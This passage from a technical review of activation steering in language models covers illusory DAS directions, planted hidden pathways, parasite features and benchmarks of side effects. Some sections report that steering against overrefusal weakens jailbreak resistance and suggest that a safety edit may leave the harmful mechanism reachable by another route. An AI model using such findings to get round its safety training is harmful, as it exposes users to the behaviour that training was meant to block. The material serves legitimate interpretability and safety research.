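Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to hold the target concept alongside other information, but they did not test this. Another explanation is that lengthening activations gives the outputs of later layers less weight in the residual stream. Transformers normalise each layer's input, so lengthening every activation by 20% does not directly change what the next layer computes, but that layer's output is then added to a longer vector. If later layers produce worse outputs when given a strongly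 rotated activation, reducing the weight of those outputs could help.

They also restored each activation's original length after adding the same fixed vector to every token, and this made little difference. COAST's advantage over plain addition may therefore have come mainly from adapting the change to each activation rather than from preserving its length.

### Why the strength needed varies between prompts

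The same steering vector at the same strength can work on one prompt, do nothing on another, and have the opposite of its intended effect on a third. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, and moving an activation along one also moves it along others.

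On their account, each prompt has an ideal direction of change, called the axis, which leads from its current activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. A general steering vector, built from many examples, usually has some component perpendicular to the axis. They summarise this component in a plane, like the cross-section of a cylinder. In some sectors of the plane, the component helps bring out the target concept. In others, it favours competing concepts, so the target appears only with stronger steering or not at all.

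To test this, they estimated the axis for each prompt by comparing its activation with that of a version that asked for the concept. They then gradually removed the perpendicular part of the steering vector. As they predicted, keeping more of it in Gemma-2B made both the concept and invalid text appear at lower steering strengths. However, removing the perpendicular part also shortens the vector, by half if the vector is at 60 degrees to the axis. The difference in length could therefore explain at least some of both results.

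Gao and colleagues also argue that the helpful sectors cannot be worked out from the axis. Suppose formality is the direction (1, 0), politeness is (0, 1) and deference is (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) between two activations could then reflect either more formality and politeness or more deference. They found no meaningful correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of two prompts' axes and the similarity of the strengths they needed. This fits the hypothesis, though errors in judging when the concept first appeared would also weaken the correlation.

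Some variation comes from the steering vector itself. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions and the steering direction clearly separated examples with and without the behaviour. If two training differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), 45 degrees from both. Rescaling the average to a standard length hides this disagreement, so the rescaled length does not indicate how well the vector represents the behaviour.

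A developer can use these checks to identify behaviours that will be hard to steer, but not to find the right strength for an individual prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise predict that the strength at which a token becomes most probable depends on the context, and they recommend adapting the strength to the prompt. For a given direction and layer, the size of the steering change predicts average damage well until the output stops depending on the prompt, but a strength chosen from averages may be too weak for some prompts and needlessly disruptive for others.

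## Can tests tell whether a feature really causes the behaviour?

A causally targeted edit works as intended only if researchers have found the value that the model uses. DAS, the main method for finding such values, learns whichever direction best produces the expected output. But changing an activation can also produce that output through parts of the model that play no role in the behaviour on ordinary inputs. Existing tests detect only some of these cases.

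### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that shows whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and contributes very little.

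The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in the hidden activations of that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They patched from a version of the sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model favour "John". The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary", measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference disappears, and a negative number means it grew stronger.

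| What the patch copies | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the output matrix W maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read. All three patches have similar effects in the residual stream, as they should if the direction carries the signal. In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthens it. The MLP direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one, as in the earlier network with three hidden units.

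The MLP patch made the model choose "John" in only 4.2% of cases, but several components normally supply the signal together, so half of the preference is a lot for one component. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction reveals little about what the layer has learned.

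They expect to find one in any MLP layer that lies between a component that writes a signal and a component that reads it. In GPT-2 Small, W turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output. The activations will usually differ between the two kinds of input along some direction in these dimensions. W can also produce an output in any direction, so some change to the hidden activations will always imitate the signal.

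### Is the direction really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so the method for finding illusions can reject explanations that its inventors accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

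The objection is partly that a genuine representation may include dimensions that later layers do not use. Suppose a layer stores x in both entries of its activation, as (x, x), and the next layer reads only the second entry. The direction (1, 1) correctly describes where the layer stores x, although half of its squared length lies in the unused first entry. So a direction is not necessarily misleading just because later layers do not use part of it.

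In this example, however, the patch would work just as well without the disconnected part, and so would a patch of the whole activation. The MLP direction fails both checks. It's also possible that the MLP contains two genuine signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one layer after another.

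Under either explanation, the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the choice of name on ordinary inputs. Editing the model along this direction adds a new contribution to the output and leaves the signal from layers 7 and 8 in place.

### Harmless and harmful departures from ordinary activations

A patch can combine parts of two ordinary activations into one that never occurs naturally. If ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but taking one entry from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports measurable departures from natural activations for DAS, SAEs and patching with a difference of means.

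The paper calls a departure harmless if it does not affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. Activating such a pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a value, but not the claim that changing the value controls the output.

In a small network from the paper, steering with a difference of means can switch on a hidden pathway. The network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it chooses class A if any hidden unit is active. The third unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive. Class A contains the examples (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of these examples activates the third unit.

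The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. The network therefore chooses class A through a unit that is never active for a real member of that class. Adding the same vector to the second class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates the first unit, as one ordinary class A input does. The same steering vector can thus work through the normal route on some inputs and a hidden route on others.

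The hidden route can also cause side effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit and a number representing the context both contribute to the score for a new class, C. When this number is 0.5, the steered network still outputs class A. When it is 0.9, steering raises class C's score from −0.1 to 0.4, above class A's 0.25. Without steering, no context value below 1 makes the network output class C. A developer who tested only the first context would see a successful intervention with no side effects, and testing every context is impossible in a real model.

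### Planting false pathways

In a real model, researchers usually can't tell whether an intervention has worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters), and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

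Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP layer and computes

a = max(0, uᵀx − b),

where u is a direction and the threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of uᵀx on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes the activation past the threshold, the unit changes the score for one of the answers. Switching the planted units off then reveals whether a successful intervention depended on them.

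Liu and Chen built four versions, in which the planted signal acts through new units, one existing neuron, 64 existing neurons, or 128 existing neurons. In the last version, each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural. The full benchmark covers about 1.4 million interventions.

They first tested whether interventions that rely on planted pathways produce activations further from natural ones. They scored each distance measure by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. Two common measures are the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local pattern that nearby activations form. Both scored below chance on the gender task (0.21 to 0.46), and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Other distance measures gave inconsistent results.

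Scores below 0.5 mean that the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. This counts against the idea that a small intervention is probably faithful. If a model has a sensitive hidden pathway, a search for the smallest effective change may be more likely to find that pathway.

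### Testing the layers after the intervention

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the later layers instead:

1. Run the unmodified model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer.
2. Intervene on the model and note its answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its ordinary range for that answer.
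4. Divide the resulting loss in the answer's lead over the alternative by the typical lead on ordinary prompts.

Suppose the typical lead is 4. If the intervention gives a lead of 5, and limiting the neurons reduces it to 1, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. A high score means the answer depends on neurons operating outside their ordinary range.

The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, at distinguishing false from genuine successes in the three versions where individual neurons behave unusually. Liu and Chen treat this as a basic check, because the test looks for exactly the kind of activity they planted. The version with 128 neurons in their normal ranges is more informative, and scores there fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving each layer's activations towards similar natural ones before limiting the neurons raised the scores to between 0.73 and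 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On Qwen's gender task, no version of the test was reliably better than chance.

### Optimisation finds the false pathways

The benchmark also shows how often DAS uses a hidden pathway when one is available. The table gives the percentage of successful DAS interventions in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead, for the three versions visible in individual neurons.

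| Model | Gender task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

On the gender task, DAS relied on planted pathways for 81% to 100% of its successes. It used them less on the verb task, where the model's own signal is strong. The training objective rewards only the correct output, so it does not favour the natural route. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main directions that carry the model's own signal, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases on the gender task, mostly through planted pathways.

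A direction learned before the pathways were planted can have the same problem if the intervention is too strong. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, then planted the pathways and applied the learned directions at up to four times their normal strength. Between 31% and 77% of the successes on the gender task depended mainly on the planted pathways. Steering along the correct direction may therefore stop being causally targeted when a developer increases the steering strength.

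These percentages do not measure how often hidden pathways occur in ordinary models. Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong. Exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of natural activity changes the log-odds of the answer by about 3. When every neuron stayed in its normal range, DAS also used the pathways much less often, in 6% to 25% of successes on the gender task.

### What the test finds in unmodified models

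Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways in models without planted units, counting an intervention as suspicious if its score exceeded 1. At most 0.8% of successes with standard methods were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Even when they excluded part of the genuine signal in Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes were suspicious. The model probably represents the signal in more directions than the researchers excluded.

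The results for Qwen2.5-7B were different when DAS could not use the main signal directions. About 30% of its successes on the verb task were suspicious (49 of 154 in one setting), as were 12% to 14% on the gender task. These successes involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because the true mechanism is unknown and later layers may react to the limits on their neurons in ways that raise the score.

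The test found almost no suspicious cases elsewhere, but this is only partly reassuring because it can miss false successes. On the planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of false successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other token positions. In the two largest models, it covers only every second MLP layer.

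### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the name experiment, both learned directions had a larger effect than the whole activation that contained them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the score by wᵀΔ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

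(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. Since Δ is the sum of its components along them, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

Σ (wᵀdᵢ)(dᵢᵀΔ) = wᵀΔ.

One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. If the MLP in the name experiment followed this rule exactly, the rest of its activation would contribute about −55%, bringing the total down from the learned direction's 46.7% to −8%.

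The table shows two examples with Δ = (1, 0), so the source and base differ only in the first entry.

| Gradient w | Effect of the whole | Effect of the best direction | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. In the first example, copying along it changes the second entry by 0.35, even though the two inputs do not differ there. This change raises the output, but also copying along the perpendicular direction would cancel it. In the second example, the output ignores the only entry that differs, so copying everything has no effect. Copying along the best direction still has an effect, because that direction links the ignored entry to one the output uses. The misleading MLP direction has this form.

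A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the right value more cleanly, but it does not prove that the direction is wrong either. The residual-stream direction in the name experiment also had a larger effect than the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues give several other reasons to think it carries the genuine signal. Nor does an equal effect prove that a direction is right, since the misleading patch in the network with three hidden units has the same effect as copying the whole hidden layer. The comparison measures how much of an effect the model itself produces at that location, not whether the direction represents the intended value.

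### The training objective chooses the size of the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole of the last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The median effect of DAS at that activation was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they replaced cross-entropy with the squared error relative to the true effect, DAS typically came within 3% of it.

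They then compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 locations inside six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. The median size of these changes was only 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

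In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole layer-10 activation at the verb had about 10% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while changing only the direction learned by DAS had 86% of that effect. When the researchers held the attention patterns in later layers fixed, the DAS figure fell to 9%. The learned direction had mainly worked by making later tokens attend more to the verb.

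Across all the locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess over whole-activation patching. This suggests one reason Liu and Chen found so few suspicious cases in similar models. Their test detects MLP neurons outside their usual range, and a learned direction can change where a model attends without pushing neurons out of that range.

### Parasite features

A false target does not have to use a dormant part of the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions that join two directions with unrelated functions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. Patching then makes it look as if the model uses the first direction to determine the output.

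Their main example is a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". A language model should use "is" in both cases, so no internal value for gender should control whether the verb is singular or plural.

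Suppose, though, that an activation has two entries. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second makes the verb singular if negative and plural if positive. Both subjects are singular, so the man's activation is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). An intervention can take the difference between their first entries, 2, and add it to both entries of the man's activation. That activation becomes (1, 1), and the model writes "are".

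Ordinary DAS can't quite do this here. It reads and writes along the same direction, so it can add at most half of the difference to the second entry, which brings that entry to 0. It would succeed if the two genders were twice as far apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that both ordinary DAS and more flexible linear maps can produce such false features, though the conditions are stricter for ordinary DAS.

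Their experiments allowed DAS an extra linear step in two dimensions. This made gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, with a much stronger effect than ordinary DAS had. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, but researchers had considered the other main example plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores a value for the carry, changing it to 0 should turn the answer from 91 into 81.

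The extended version of DAS found a direction that did this. However, additions with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed by ten along a perpendicular one. In a comparison using subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verbs. Removing the two dimensions found for the carry lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently did not need the supposed carry value, though other components may have compensated for its removal.

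Parasite features may be harder to detect than dormant pathways. The model routinely uses the direction that changes the verb, so the altered activation can resemble one that occurs naturally for a different sentence. A test for unusual activity may therefore miss the change.

### Consequences for side effects

None of these experiments measured damage to unrelated abilities, so we can only infer the side effects from how the false targets work. The parasite feature is the clearest case. In the two-entry example, the intervention makes the verb plural but also changes the stored gender from masculine to feminine. If a later layer uses that entry to choose a pronoun, the model may write "she" about the man. Changing only the second entry would avoid this.

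An intervention through a dormant pathway may change the model's answer about who is president without changing the answers that follow from it, such as who is first lady. Such an edit only forces one output, even if researchers found it with a causal method. Its training score would not distinguish it from an edit that also makes the implied changes, because the score measures only that output.

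An edit may also leave the original mechanism intact. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the possibility that a safety edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour suppresses it through a route the model does not normally use. A prompt that avoids this new route could then bring the behaviour back through the usual one. They have not tested this, and their results come from copying activations between inputs, not from steering or weight edits.

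### Remedies and their limits

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP. Every update at a token position passes through the stream, so an earlier component's signal can't bypass a patch at that position. This helped in the name experiment, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu and Chen's interventions all acted on the residual stream, as did those that produced parasite features.

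Another approach, from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, adds a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty made patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations by more than three quarters, and the learned directions worked better on new groups of classes. But the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures from natural activations alike, and Liu and Chen's false successes were often already closer to natural activations.

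Liu and Chen therefore penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on visible planted pathways from almost 100% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked only when the genuine signal was available. When they excluded that signal's main directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. They have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

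Changing the training target helps correct the size of the effect. In the six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, and most of the excess disappeared. Training it to match the effect of replacing the entire input did not work in those models, because a single location normally produces only part of that effect. Even with a correct target, DAS may not find the right direction, as the network with three hidden units shows.

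A more demanding check is to change what the correct output should be after the intervention. The state-tracking edit passed, but the check requires a known rule for the correct output, which researchers rarely have for a fact or a tendency to refuse requests.

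## How steering methods compare on the same tests of side effects

A steering method that hardly changes the target behaviour will usually have few side effects, so a low count of side effects means little unless we also know how much the target behaviour changed. Ideally, researchers would adjust each method until all of them produced the target behaviour equally often, then measure what else had changed. They would also need to compare changes of equal size to separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its targeting. Most studies instead tune each method for its own best result.

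### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé test for side effects at three levels. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity covers whether that related behaviour persists when conditions change. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of general specificity, two included at least partial tests of control specificity, and none included tests of robust specificity.

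They compared five methods on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B:

- adding the difference of means between desired and undesired examples;
- adding the weights of a linear probe that separates those examples;
- adding a supervised vector, trained directly to make the desired answers more probable;
- ReFT-r1, which combines the training goals of the probe and the supervised vector;
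- partial orthogonalisation, which takes a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts its overlap with a direction for justified refusals, and removes the result from the activations.

All five methods learn their directions from labelled examples, and Goyal and Daumé did not test whether the models use those directions. Where a method had an adjustable strength, they chose the strength that best balanced the target behaviour against the related behaviour, and they did not match the methods on efficacy or intervention size.

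In the overrefusal test, every method raised the share of harmless requests that the models answered by 4 to 32 percentage points when the requests resembled the training examples. On a harder set of harmless requests, four methods raised this share by 5 to 57 points, while the supervised vector sometimes lowered it. The methods mostly preserved the models' general abilities. The clearest exception was the supervised vector on Qwen2.5-7B, which lowered the MMLU score from 62% to 33%. The models also still refused most plainly harmful requests, and their refusal rate fell by at most 10 points.

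Robust specificity was much worse. When the harmful requests came with jailbreak prompts, every method lowered the safety score of every model. In 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model, the score fell more than it did on plain harmful requests. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to protect this behaviour, but leaving those out made little overall difference.

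On Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised vector weakened resistance to jailbreaks the least, but it also hardly reduced overrefusal, so comparisons of side effects need to take efficacy into account. Llama-3.2-3B allows a fairer comparison, because partial orthogonalisation and ReFT-r1 both gained 28 points there on requests similar to the training examples. ReFT-r1 lowered the safety score on plain harmful requests by 7 points, while partial orthogonalisation raised it by 1. Both methods weakened resistance to jailbreaks, though partial orthogonalisation did so slightly less. Separating the target behaviour from a related one may therefore help, though results from one model are weak evidence.

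Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak prompts move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to disguised harmful ones. They base this on only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so disguised harmful requests might be more clearly separated from harmless ones in some other direction.

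### Following the right text and the wrong one

Their second test, which involved no attacks, aimed to make a model follow a text in its prompt even when the text contradicts what the model has memorised. For example, the text might say that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. Control specificity is whether the model can still answer from memory when the prompt contains no such text. Robust specificity is whether it can still do so when the prompt contains a related but irrelevant text, such as one about Kentucky's win in 1996.

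The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering with the difference of means.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Irrelevant text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 | 55 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 | 62 → 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 | 49 → 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 | 29 → 24 |

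The other four methods produced the same pattern. Steering seems to have made the models rely on whatever text they were given, relevant or not. Each training example contained either a text the model should follow or no text, so the examples didn't distinguish following a relevant text from following any text. A causal test with the same examples could also have failed to distinguish them.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) builds similar checks into a benchmark. It tests control, preserved abilities and robustness with the steering fixed at one setting, so a developer can't improve the results by retuning the method for each condition.

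### Side effects on other safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety* (an earlier version was called SteeringControl), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of side effects. They used 18 datasets to test refusal, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one of five goals: less refusal, fewer contradictions of a given text, fewer invented facts, less explicit bias or less implicit bias.

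If y is a score before steering and y′ the score after it, on a scale from 0 to 1, they define effectiveness as the average over the target's tests of

(y′ − y)/(1 − y).

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 is 50% effective. Entanglement measures side effects. It is the square root of the average of (y′ − y)² over all the other tests, where y and y′ are a test's scores before and after steering. If four other scores change by +3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is 2.5 points. Because the changes are squared, an unrequested improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size.

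Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. The social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring particular brands and needlessly prolonging a conversation. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

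Steering toward the same goal could also have different side effects in different models. Suppressing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much more biased and worse at moral judgement, but had almost no such effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Reducing contradictions of a given text shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward.

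Siu and colleagues limited how disruptive steering could be but did not match interventions for size or efficacy. By default, they rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Removing this limit made steering of refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Even with the limit, steering caused the changes of over 10% in Llama's social behaviour. Like COAST's measure, an average over ordinary prompts gives little weight to behaviour that those prompts seldom test.

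### Comparing methods with a ratio

Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. The most informative comparison is between directional ablation and ACE, because both start from the difference-of-means direction. Directional ablation removes the activations' component along that direction throughout the model, while ACE acts at one layer and sets the component to its average value in examples without the behaviour.

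| Steered behaviour | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ACE | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Refusal | Directional ablation | – | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Bias | ACE | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Bias | Directional ablation | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

ACE had the better ratio of benefit to side effects for refusal, while directional ablation had the better ratio for bias. Intervening at fewer places therefore did not consistently reduce side effects for a given benefit.

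The ratio is also a poor substitute for comparing methods at matched efficacy, because a method that does very little can have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller. Most developers would not choose a method for that reason. An effectiveness of 2% with entanglement of 0.25% gives a ratio of 8, as does an effectiveness of 56% with entanglement of 7%. The highest ratio for bias was 8.4, although bias steering always closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

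Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which changes the activations only when a prompt resembles examples of prompts that should be steered. For refusal, it was as effective as steering without the limit on disruption, and entanglement stayed close to the level with the limit. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration, so the condition triggered too often. Choosing which inputs to steer is a separate problem from finding the right internal value. Conditional steering can be useful even if the steering direction is imperfect, since it leaves the activations unchanged for prompts that don't meet the condition.

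None of these comparisons tests whether the models use the steered directions, and Siu and colleagues make no causal claim about those directions. They hypothesize that side effects arise because models store many concepts in overlapping directions.

### Unrelated changes behind a better score

A single score can make a side effect look like a success. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in models with further fine-tuning. The aggregate measure hid this difference.

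Steering can raise a model's bias score without making its relevant answers any less biased. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers 48% of the time, unstereotyped answers 32% and irrelevant answers 20%, and that steering changes these figures to 57%, 38% and 5%. The ratio of stereotyped to unstereotyped answers is still 3 to 2, but a score that multiplies the share of relevant answers by a measure of balance would rise by 19%. Reporting the share of each kind of answer separately would show what had changed.

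The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. If so, a vector tested on a pretrained model may be less precise on the fine-tuned version that people use.

### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, directly compare causal selection of a target with other ways of choosing it. Their method looks for attention heads that influence a whole response, instead of a single next word:

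1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and record the model's response to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt.
3. Calculate how probable this makes the verse response relative to the prose response.
4. Repeat for every head, rank the heads by their average effect over all the pairs, and steer those with the highest scores.

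If p′ is the model's probability for a whole response after the replacement in step 2, a head's score on one pair is

log p′(verse response) − log p′(prose response).

The other tasks were to make a model refuse requests and to make it more critical of a poem the user loves. The researchers compared this activation patching with attribution patching, with choosing heads at random, and with choosing them by how accurately a linear probe could read the concept from them. They also tried knockouts, which set a head's output to zero to test whether the model depends on it. The models were Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B.

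Each selection was tested with 12 shares of the heads and 10 steering strengths. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the published results for each model and task.

| How the selected heads were steered | Patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
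| Adding the difference of means | 51 | 41 | 37 | 32 |
| Replacing the output with an average | 39 | 16 | 37 | 27 |
| Trained steering (ReFT) | 31 | 21 | 29 | 24 |
| All three | 40 | 26 | 34 | 27 |

Patching and attribution patching tied for the best overall average. But most of their advantage over probes comes from one way of steering, adding the difference of means. With the other two, the gap is only about 2 points. The averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, so they partly measure how easy it is to find a setting that works.

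Knockouts are also a causal test, but selecting heads by knockout worked no better on average than selecting them at random. A knockout tests whether a head is necessary for the existing response, so it can miss heads whose role other heads can take over. Patching is much closer to steering because it tests whether changing a head's output makes the new response more likely.

The comparison doesn't control for the size of the changes. Every selection of heads used the same list of strengths, but each strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on the head. Patching may favour heads whose outputs differ greatly between the two prompts, and those heads would also have longer difference-of-means vectors. Some of patching's advantage could therefore come from larger changes.

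### Local steering can do more damage

Causal methods for selecting heads did not do well on side effects in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' tests. The methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower MMLU scores the most, while steering every head at the lowest strength often produced the target behaviour with little loss on MMLU. The tests did not compare the methods at equal efficacy, so more effective steering may explain some of the extra damage, but the results are not evidence that steering a smaller set of causal heads is safer.

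One possible reason is that steering fewer heads requires a larger change to each. For refusal in Qwen, the best difference-of-means setting steered 9% of the heads at a strength of 7 and succeeded 94% of the time. If the vectors for all the heads were equally long, the total squared length of this change would be 0.09 × 7², or about 4.4 times that of steering every head at a strength of 1. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers because dividing a change this way reduces its total squared length.

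Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that localisation may be unnecessary for simple on-or-off behaviours. Some of their tasks were easy. Steering a random 3% of heads made a model more critical every time on the prompts used to build the vectors. The researchers expect causal selection to matter more when a developer controls several concepts at once, but they haven't tested this.

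Causal selection has an even narrower lead in a smaller comparison. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects small parts of the activations that differ consistently between desired and undesired examples, and argues that these parts have a stable causal effect on the output. On Gemma-2-9B, this rule scored 83.96, compared with 83.12 for selection by the difference in activation and 79.08 for random selection. These scores measure performance on the target, so they do not show that the small gain over activation differences reduces side effects.

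### Steering fewer dimensions

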